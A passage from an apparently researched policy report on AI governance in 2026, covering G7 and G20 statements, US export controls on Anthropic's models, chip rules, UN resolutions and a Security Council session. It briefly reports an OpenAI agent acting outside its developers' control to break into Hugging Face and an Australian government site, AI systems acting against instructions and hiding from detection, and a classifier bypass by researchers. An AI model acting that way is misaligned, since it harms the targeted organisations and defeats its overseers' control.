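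| Dangers | weapons, hacking, self-copying models, bias, disinformation | "negative externalities" | "potential risks", with attention to finance, jobs and cybersecurity |

### The company heads who met the leaders

On the last day at Evian, the leaders held a working session with about a dozen heads of technology companies. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, an analysis for a University of Toronto research group, Bitter (2026) writes that founders and chief executives of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined such a session for the first time. France invited at least one company from every G7 country and one from India, which Bitter takes as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on American suppliers. Their concern had a recent cause, because Washington had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of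 its models five days earlier. Participants also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to such models.

There is no sign that the executives shaped the statement. In his closing remarks the same day, President Macron described the session as one the leaders had "just held", so negotiators had probably already settled the text. The statement gives the companies a more lasting role by naming them among those with whom finance ministers should coordinate. In 2023 the G7 told developers how to behave, but at Evian it gave tasks to its own officials and wanted developers to help with them.

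This makes practical sense because a central bank cannot prepare for a model that finds flaws in banking software unless someone with access to the model explains what it can do. In June 2026, that was usually the company that built it. But this means companies help to describe the risks of their own products, and the leaders did not ask for an independent check of the companies' descriptions.

In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) wanted better regulation of frontier models to keep them from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten cybersecurity or society. He said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform where democracies would set common standards and share what they learned about security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. None of this is in the growth statement. In early September, Henna Virkkunen,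 the European Commission's technology chief, said the G7 was still discussing the testing of models before release and access for partners (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)).

Bitter also quotes a unanimous pledge at Evian on impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing "artificial intelligence models and algorithmic systems". The growth statement does not contain this pledge. The quoted phrase would suit the leaders' text on protecting children online, where video recommendation algorithms are a central worry, so it is poor evidence that the G7 agreed to evaluate frontier models together.

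### The G20 and the word "trustworthy"

The G20 based its vocabulary on the OECD's principles in 2019 and stayed close to them for years. In September 2025, its digital ministers met in Cape Town under South Africa's presidency. The G20's *Digital Economy Working Group Chair's Statement* (2025) describes an inclusive and sustainable digital future that allows the "full enjoyment of human rights", and it stresses "safety, resilience, security and trust". Because it is a chair's statement, it is better evidence of South Africa's priorities than of the whole group's.

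The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and cut the working groups to four, covering growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade. It also excluded South Africa from the year's meetings, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. Technology ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and issued a statement on 2 September.

The G20 ministers kept more of the older language than the American agenda would suggest. They acknowledged the G20 AI Principles, used "human-centric" three times, and paired "secure" with "trustworthy" seven times (G20 (2026)). The AI Prosperity Objectives, a companion text on jobs and skills, also recognise "human-centric and reliable approaches to secure AI adoption" (G20 (2026)). However, the main statement refers to respect for "fundamental freedoms" instead of human rights. It uses the word "safety" once, in a passage about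 using AI to compare product test data from different countries. The ministers do not mention frontier models, cyberattacks or weapons.

They write that consumers will choose the AI models that suit them best "through free market competition". This works for many qualities of a chatbot, such as its price or how well it writes, but not for the dangers that the Hiroshima code lists. A satisfied customer has no way of knowing whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and no particular reason to switch if it would.

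The ministers also adopted the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which cover research, testing, commercial use and regulation. Under the principles, governments should first apply each sector's existing rules, "where appropriate", and write new ones only to fill gaps. They should also consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption". Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, argued that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem" (Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026)).

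For most AI he has a point, since a medicines regulator will understand diagnostic software better than a new AI office would. But the approach suits frontier models badly. A model that can break into computers threatens banks, hospitals and power companies, and a regulator for one sector normally sees it only after release. The principles do allow new rules for "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and a government could rely on that phrase to regulate frontier models. This may be why the EU, with its AI Act already in force, could accept the text.

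### The American request for no new oversight bodies

Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new regulatory organisations to oversee AI development, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, thought this approach was effective because it avoided arguments over particular rules and targeted the bodies that could write them.

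The request did not make it into the text. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says the principles call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, but they contain no such clause. The closest they come is a preference for existing sector rules. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that getting everyone to agree had been an "enormous amount of work", and the clause may have been left out to help secure that agreement. The ministers also called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology. That wording suits an American government that rejects global rules, but it also protects any European government that wants its own regulator.

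Lutnick said that all the G20 nations, including China and Russia, had endorsed the principles. Fingerlakes1.com's *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) does not list South Africa among the participants, although it does list Poland, which is not a G20 member in its own right. The ministers call themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill", which covers only those who attended.

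Several participants wanted more than the text offers. Canada's government said beforehand that its delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called on the G20 to set up safety tests for AI systems. Virkkunen said afterwards that recent attacks by rogue AI models required governments to coordinate closely, and that agreement among so many countries was not easy.

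Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the opposite view and advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm". By September 2026 this advice no longer clearly supported light regulation, because harm from AI systems acting outside their developers' control was no longer hypothetical. That summer, an OpenAI agent had done so and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

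The American government had not settled the matter at home either. It had a framework that let officials examine some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026), it was also debating a regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Voluntary review by an existing agency is compatible with what the Americans asked of others, but a new regulator would not be. David Sacks, an outside adviser to President Trump, told the ministers by video that he opposed creating one.

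### Host politics and new capabilities

The G7's wording moved from safety in 2023 to prosperity in 2025, and then to a narrow focus on cybersecurity and finance in 2026. National security was already in the 2025 text. The leaders are discussing frontier models again, but they have not returned to the word "safe" and still do not mention weapons or loss of control. The G20 has had no period focused on safety. Its texts moved from rights and inclusion towards growth and kept "trustworthy" throughout.

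The host's politics cannot explain all of this. Canada hosted the G7 when "safe" disappeared, yet it argued for "public trust and safety" at Chapel Hill a year later. France hosted Evian, and its president wanted regulation that the text does not mention. In a group that works by consensus, the change of government in Washington in January 2025 accounts better for what the G7 left out. (Canada also had a new prime minister in 2025, so its own priorities may have moved as well.)

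Frontier models most likely returned to the G7's wording because of their new capabilities. The American administration was the same at the Kananaskis and Evian summits, but between them Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. The leaders also gave the rapid advance of frontier models as their reason. The American order to Anthropic gave the allies a second motive, fear of losing access, but Washington justified the order on national security grounds, so that fear probably also stems from the new capabilities.

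Chapel Hill shows that governments don't always mention frontier AI in a text just because the models are capable. The models were no weaker than in June, and the attack on Hugging Face had happened since then. Stan reported that in the same week the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The technology ministers at Chapel Hill didn't mention that risk. The main differences from Evian were the host, the agenda it had set, and a larger group that included China and Russia. The comparison is imperfect because technology ministers have a narrower job than leaders and may have left cyber risk to their finance colleagues. Even so, the seven governments that had written about frontier models in June accepted a text that didn't mention those models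 in September, when the United States was chair.

G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles for formal adoption when they meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Their declaration was still under negotiation on 4 December. Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for the G20, said the draft was well advanced but that disagreements remained, including over trade (RIA Novosti's *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД* (2026)). Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, takes over the G20 in 2027. An official quoted in Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) expected debt and international finance to be one of its priorities.

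## Who should have access to the most capable models and chips?

A government that treats a model as a matter of national security has to decide who may use it. In June 2026 the American government required all foreign nationals, Canadians and Russians alike, to have a licence to use Anthropic's two most capable models. The models were available again within three weeks, but by then allies had learned that Washington could cut off their access by sending a letter.

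### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic was already restricting access itself. In April it had announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of software flaws, and it let only about 200 organisations, including the US government, use the model, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). On 9 June it released two successors built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

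Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report, and on the afternoon of Friday 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter. He required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

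In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling products over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new models. Its later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a financial interest in the dispute because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, but outsiders could check this claim using the other models. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, replied that some things were "simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation", as quoted in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government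 orders limiting foreign access*.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, and staff and computing power for testing them.

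Mythos 5's foreign partners no longer legally needed a licence, but they were still waiting to regain access. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government on when to restore it.

### Is using a model an export?

This was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations also let his department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Another law firm, Mayer Brown, accepted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to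 Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but found no precedent for using a rule about certain countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

It is also doubtful that Anthropic had exported anything. A user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought it lacked that power.

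The department's best reply would be that access can amount to a transfer. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, rejects this argument. The regulations do not restrict giving a foreigner in the United States the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The essay concludes that a chatbot's answers likewise should not count as an export just because a rival could use them for distillation.

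On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the legal basis and evidence behind the order (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada sued five days later. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

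### The allies and the "trusted partners" scheme

Allied governments were used to American controls on chips, but an order against the models themselves was new, and it did not distinguish allies from adversaries. President Macron called it "a good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but "a bad thing" that their reaction was "in some regards strictly nationalist" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026)). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the shutdown raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips, according to the Estonian magazine Arvutimaailm's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

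At the opening dinner of the G7 summit in Evian, delegates and Lutnick discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. A partner could be a country or a company, one diplomat said in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A trusted country might choose which of its banks and power companies got the model, but Washington would probably make that choice if the partners were companies. The leaders did not mention the scheme in their statement, but Macron expected progress within weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's interest because nobody would buy American AI if they feared a sudden shut-off (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

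The phrase "trusted partners" appeared in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, but it covered American organisations and their foreign staff. The controls ended four days later, which removed the need for an exemption. The G7 was still discussing access for partners in early September. That month Washington made a short-lived request to delay access to new models for Britain's AI Security Institute. This was another bad sign, because few others could count on being trusted if Washington hesitated over a body that had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

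### Chips in third countries

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could get round this by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule against the practice, and the rule took effect three days later. The department's export control bureau announced it as a measure on "American Super Intelligence Technology", using President Trump's preferred term for AI (BIS, 2026).

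Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides or will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies or to customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), warns that if a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the authorities will presume that the supplier knew about a prohibited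 use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that companies there will pass them on to China. About 40 countries were already subject to this requirement. Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt if they report regularly, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

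The procedure was much better than in June, because the department published the rule, set a numerical limit and invited comments until January 2027. It also formally abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created and the Trump administration had never enforced. Without that category, another order against a model might have to rest on the same doubtful grounds as the June order, although Mayer Brown suggests the department could create a new category.

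China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to govern other countries' dealings with each other (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Both ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries, and the commerce ministry referred to a consensus between the two presidents. Less than two months earlier, Washington and Beijing had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. The complaint about jurisdiction is accurate as a description, because the rule affects what a Brazilian data centre may sell to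 a Chinese client. Washington argues that the chips are American technology, and that a ban on shipping them to China achieves little if Chinese companies can use the same chips over the internet.

### The accusation of distillation

Chip controls also achieve less if Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. On 8 September the US National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distillation in an advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Anthropic separately attributed distillation campaigns against its Claude models to seven laboratories based in China. Neither disclosure shows how much of China's progress in AI came from distillation.

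In October, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's achievements in AI to basic research and sustained investment, and said they had "nothing to do with the so-called stealing of trade secrets", as quoted in AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry was responding to sanctions over a man convicted of taking secrets from Google, which is a different accusation from distillation. A developer can distil a model without stealing files, by querying it as any customer does but on a far larger scale. A company that truthfully denies theft and does excellent research of its own could still have distilled a rival's model.

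Distillation could weaken safeguards too. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model, so training another model on Fable 5's answers would not copy them. But the new model would learn little about hacking from requests the classifiers had blocked.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers. No government can recall an open model once people have copies. On 20 October the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, including tools that others had built on its open code. The department feared that the products would send sensitive data to servers in China, where the Chinese government could read it, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

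The risk of sending data to China is a good reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's own chatbot, but a weaker reason to ban tools built on the open code, because an agency can run the model on its own computers without sending anything to China. A better reason would be the possibility of hidden malicious behaviour in the model, which American testers are supposed to look for in foreign systems. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and described it as a ban on AI from "Chinese companies" in general (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The order names only DeepSeek, but its practical effect may be wider. Steptoe expects it to discourage technology companies that want federal contracts from using DeepSeek's open models for anything, and perhaps other Chinese open models as well.

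Open models also limit what the US government can achieve by restricting American ones. The four House members asked Lutnick whether open models that remained available had the same ability that worried him in Anthropic's models. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one did. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 and wrote the same exploit. Barring foreigners from Fable 5 therefore did not keep that skill from them. This argument against restrictions is weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Restricting Mythos 5 could at least give defenders time to fix their software before an open model catches up.

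### Misuse, advantage, defence and dependence

Almost nobody in this dispute wants Mythos 5 to be available to everyone. Experts feared that such models could greatly speed up attacks on banks, many of which run on old and interconnected systems, and Anthropic had limited access before any government told it to. The two sides disagree about what the test for access should be. Nationality is a poor test for preventing misuse, since a French bank's security team is a safer user than an American criminal. But a government can impose a nationality test in an afternoon, while vetting users takes much longer. That speed could justify using it briefly in a real emergency, but the evidence that has come out about the Amazon report does not show one.

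Governments can also restrict access to keep a technological lead, which doesn't require showing that foreigners would misuse the technology. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule partly because it protects America's leadership in the race for superintelligence. This reasoning works best for chips, because developers need many of them to train the next models. It doesn't explain why a European bank should be denied Mythos 5, since using the model to repair the bank's software wouldn't reduce America's lead.

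European leaders argued that they needed access for defence. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," said Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission president, at Evian. No European bank had access to Mythos when she spoke. If American companies can use the best model to find and repair security flaws but European ones cannot, attackers will have easier targets in Europe, and a serious bank failure there would hurt American banks too. The argument is weaker on leaks, because every additional user is another possible source of one, which is a reason to vet users wherever they are. A scheme of trusted partners could have satisfied both the Europeans and the Americans who worried about misuse.

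It would have done less for countries outside the circle. At the New Delhi summit in February, the White House offered its partners "real AI sovereignty" built on American technology, but four months later its order cut them off from some of that technology. The European Union can try to build its own, and has proposed large computing centres and laws to support European cloud and chip companies, though critics say it is years behind. Poorer countries mostly cannot, and have been asking for computing power and skills of their own. The exemption in the chip rule may make local companies in the five newly listed countries more dependent on American cloud companies, because renting from them is now simpler than importing chips. The department could reduce that effect by quickly granting licences to local companies that can show who their customers are.

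## What can the United Nations agree on?

Poorer countries that want their own computing power and AI skills have made much of their case at the United Nations, where each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four non-binding texts on civilian uses of AI without a vote. In February 2026, the United States demanded a vote on who should sit on a new scientific panel and lost 117 to 2.

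### Four texts without a vote

The Biden administration led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, Resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024. Ten days earlier, the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), had 55 sponsors, which did not include China, India or Russia. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports that more than 120 other states backed the text by the day of adoption. China was one of them, according to *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (DW, 2024). Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, said the members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

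In the draft, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI means civilian systems that are reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, respect human rights and privacy, and serve sustainable development. Most of these qualities belong to the older vocabulary of trustworthy AI, even though two of the three adjectives are "safe" and "secure". The sponsors described risk in similar terms, warning that badly designed or misused AI could slow development, widen gaps between countries, reinforce bias and undermine reliable information. The passage on risk lists accidents and "malicious actors" last and does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, although many of the sponsors had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than five months before.

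The draft's practical paragraphs come closer to AI safety. They encourage governments to promote testing before release, ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and better physical security for AI systems. The sponsors' firmest request is for states to "refrain from or cease" using AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

China led the second resolution, 78/311, in July 2024. It focused on capacity building, out of concern that poorer countries would be left out. Its supporters also wanted a business environment for AI that did not discriminate between countries, a principle China could cite against American limits on chip sales. The United States had little reason to oppose the rest, because its own draft had already included seven sub-paragraphs on helping developing countries.

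In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in general, as an annex to the wider Pact for the Future. The Assembly declined to consider a last-minute Russian amendment to the Pact and adopted it without a vote on the text. For AI, the Compact's main result was a promise to create two bodies, one for scientific assessment and one for discussion.

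The Assembly kept this promise on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, which Costa Rica and Spain steered. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The UN's list of subjects for the Dialogue includes safe, secure and trustworthy AI, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, and "robust human oversight" of AI systems. Human oversight comes closest to addressing loss of control, but the phrase covers a clerk reviewing a refused benefit claim as well as an engineer who can shut down an AI agent.

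The American delegation, under President Trump, let this resolution pass without a vote, although it was willing to oppose another text alone that day. At the same meeting, according to the UN, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

### The vote on the scientific panel

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 seats. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN office for digital technologies and UNESCO reviewed them. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended 40 people to the Assembly (*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). Two of the 40 were from the United States and one was from Russia, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. Members serve for three years and do not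 represent their governments.

The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the American representative asked for a recorded one. The list received 117 votes in favour, from about three-fifths of the membership. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote.

The American representative called both the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In her view the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. She objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", but her argument about the UN's mandate suggests that changing the Panel's members would not have been enough.

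The Panel's task is to review existing research and report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, so it cannot regulate anything. Her argument makes more sense as a worry that if the UN has an official account of the dangers, its members may next want official rules based on it.

Ukraine supported the Panel and abstained only because of the Russian nominee. Its representative said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions and helped to run a leading state bank. Britain voted in favour but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports and settling disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Both requests could affect what the Panel writes about risk, because published procedures could show outsiders how the members reached a judgment and more material on capacity building could leave less space for risk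 in the reports.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could attend, and the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163, although *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 met together. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, focused on adoption and economic growth.

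The Dialogue did not end with a declaration that governments negotiated and endorsed. Its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary that names four areas of "emerging convergence" (UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*):

1. AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build up their own abilities as well as getting access.
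2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
3. Everyone involved must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of a system's life.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to work on the problem.

None of the four is about severe risks from frontier models. The third is also less settled than the chairs imply. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three scholars, compared the written statements and found no mention of human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the Assembly that February, so the bloc's silence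 does not mean that every member is indifferent, since joint statements tend to leave out whatever some members would resist.

The same scholars found that the governments said very little in their statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. The scholars thought universal access to AI was the theme most likely to lead to commitments.

Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, and governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and civil society, put safety first.

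At the opening, Guterres called for a pledge on child safety, guaranteed access for developing countries, and renewable power for every AI data centre by 2030. These were his own requests, though they are sometimes reported as results of the Dialogue. The Panel presented its preliminary report, and its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, recommended no policies because they feared recommendations would politicise the evidence. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion later in July, where some participants called Geneva the first real chance for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, while others had found it abstract.

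### Military AI on a separate track

Resolution 78/265 covers AI only "in the non-military domain", and the Geneva Dialogue had the same limit. Leaving out military uses made agreement easier, because governments that all want better hospital software may be enemies in a war, and few will discuss their weapons in a meeting of 163 delegations. The Council of Europe's treaty also leaves out national defence.

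Civilian and military AI are not separate technologies. "The global dialog is about civilian AI, but AI does not respect that line," Guterres told the meeting (Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). He pointed out that the same models and chips were already on the battlefield. Resolution 78/265 covers a model that finds flaws in software when a bank uses it to repair its systems, but not when an army uses it to attack a bank.

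The Assembly addressed military AI in December 2024 in Resolution 79/239, led by the Netherlands and South Korea. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, which diplomats discuss elsewhere. The Assembly has also voted on AI in nuclear command systems, which leaders use to control their nuclear forces, and members usually call a vote only when at least one of them objects. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a government can accept that principle and still not want the Assembly to discuss its command systems.

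Most of the detailed work on military AI has taken place outside the UN, at conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in 2023 and South Korea held the second in Seoul in 2024. More than 50 countries endorsed the Hague text and more than 60 endorsed the Seoul text, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore.

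Support fell at the third REAIM conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text at the conference. The number reached 40 later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45 countries in early July. The list includes neither the United States nor China. The US had endorsed the earlier Seoul text and China had not, and RSIS notes that the A Coruña text was the first from REAIM that neither country endorsed.

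France and Britain are the only permanent members of the Security Council on the Spanish list. Russia, India and Israel did not sign, but Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, did, as did South Korea, Ukraine and Türkiye.

The signatories endorsed 20 principles. They affirmed that humans are responsible for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators. They also agreed to share information about how each country oversees military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". A government could therefore sign without revealing anything, so fear of disclosure is a poor explanation for not signing.

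China's delegate at A Coruña promised to hold more exchanges with other countries and contribute to governing military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The same article cites a *Beijing Daily* reporter who attributed the American refusal to sign the REAIM text to strategic considerations and Washington's dislike of binding rules. But the text is not legally binding, and China did not sign it either.

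The new administration in Washington probably explains why the United States dropped out between Seoul and A Coruña, but not why at least 15 other countries did too. Some may have found the 20 principles too specific after what Dawn calls a "modest" blueprint in Seoul, or seen little point in promising restraint if the two strongest AI powers would not. RSIS doubted that there would be a fourth conference, and thought that any such conference should do more than produce another document.

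### The Security Council and loss of control

The Security Council is the only UN body that could make binding decisions about civilian or military AI systems, if it judged that those systems threatened international peace. It has 15 members, and any of the five permanent ones (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution.

The Security Council has discussed AI mainly when the country holding its rotating monthly presidency put it on the agenda. Britain called the first formal meeting in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's September 2025 forecast. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair an open debate in September 2025 (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and France organised a session on 23 September 2026.

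Arab News reported that at the 2023 meeting China's representative said AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the US representative warned against using it to censor or repress people. At the 2025 debate, a briefer listed loss of human control among the main risks, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to the UN's account. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, described a race to develop technology that is "not fully understood or controlled" and said it could threaten humanity's existence (Torre News' *Russia cautions against AI 'arms race'* (2025)).

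The Council had more evidence to consider at its 2026 session. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, was one of the four speakers France invited. He told the Council that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). As the Council met, Australia's prime minister told reporters that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June.

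The other speakers made more requests. Yoshua Bengio warned that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

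Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said companies should not build AI systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for sharing warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most countries already belong to the 1972 treaty against such weapons, so the ban would be easy to accept but would add little to what governments have already agreed. Amodei also asked for ways to verify what a state's or company's models can do, which would be harder but more useful.

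The permanent members replied as follows, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report and other news accounts.

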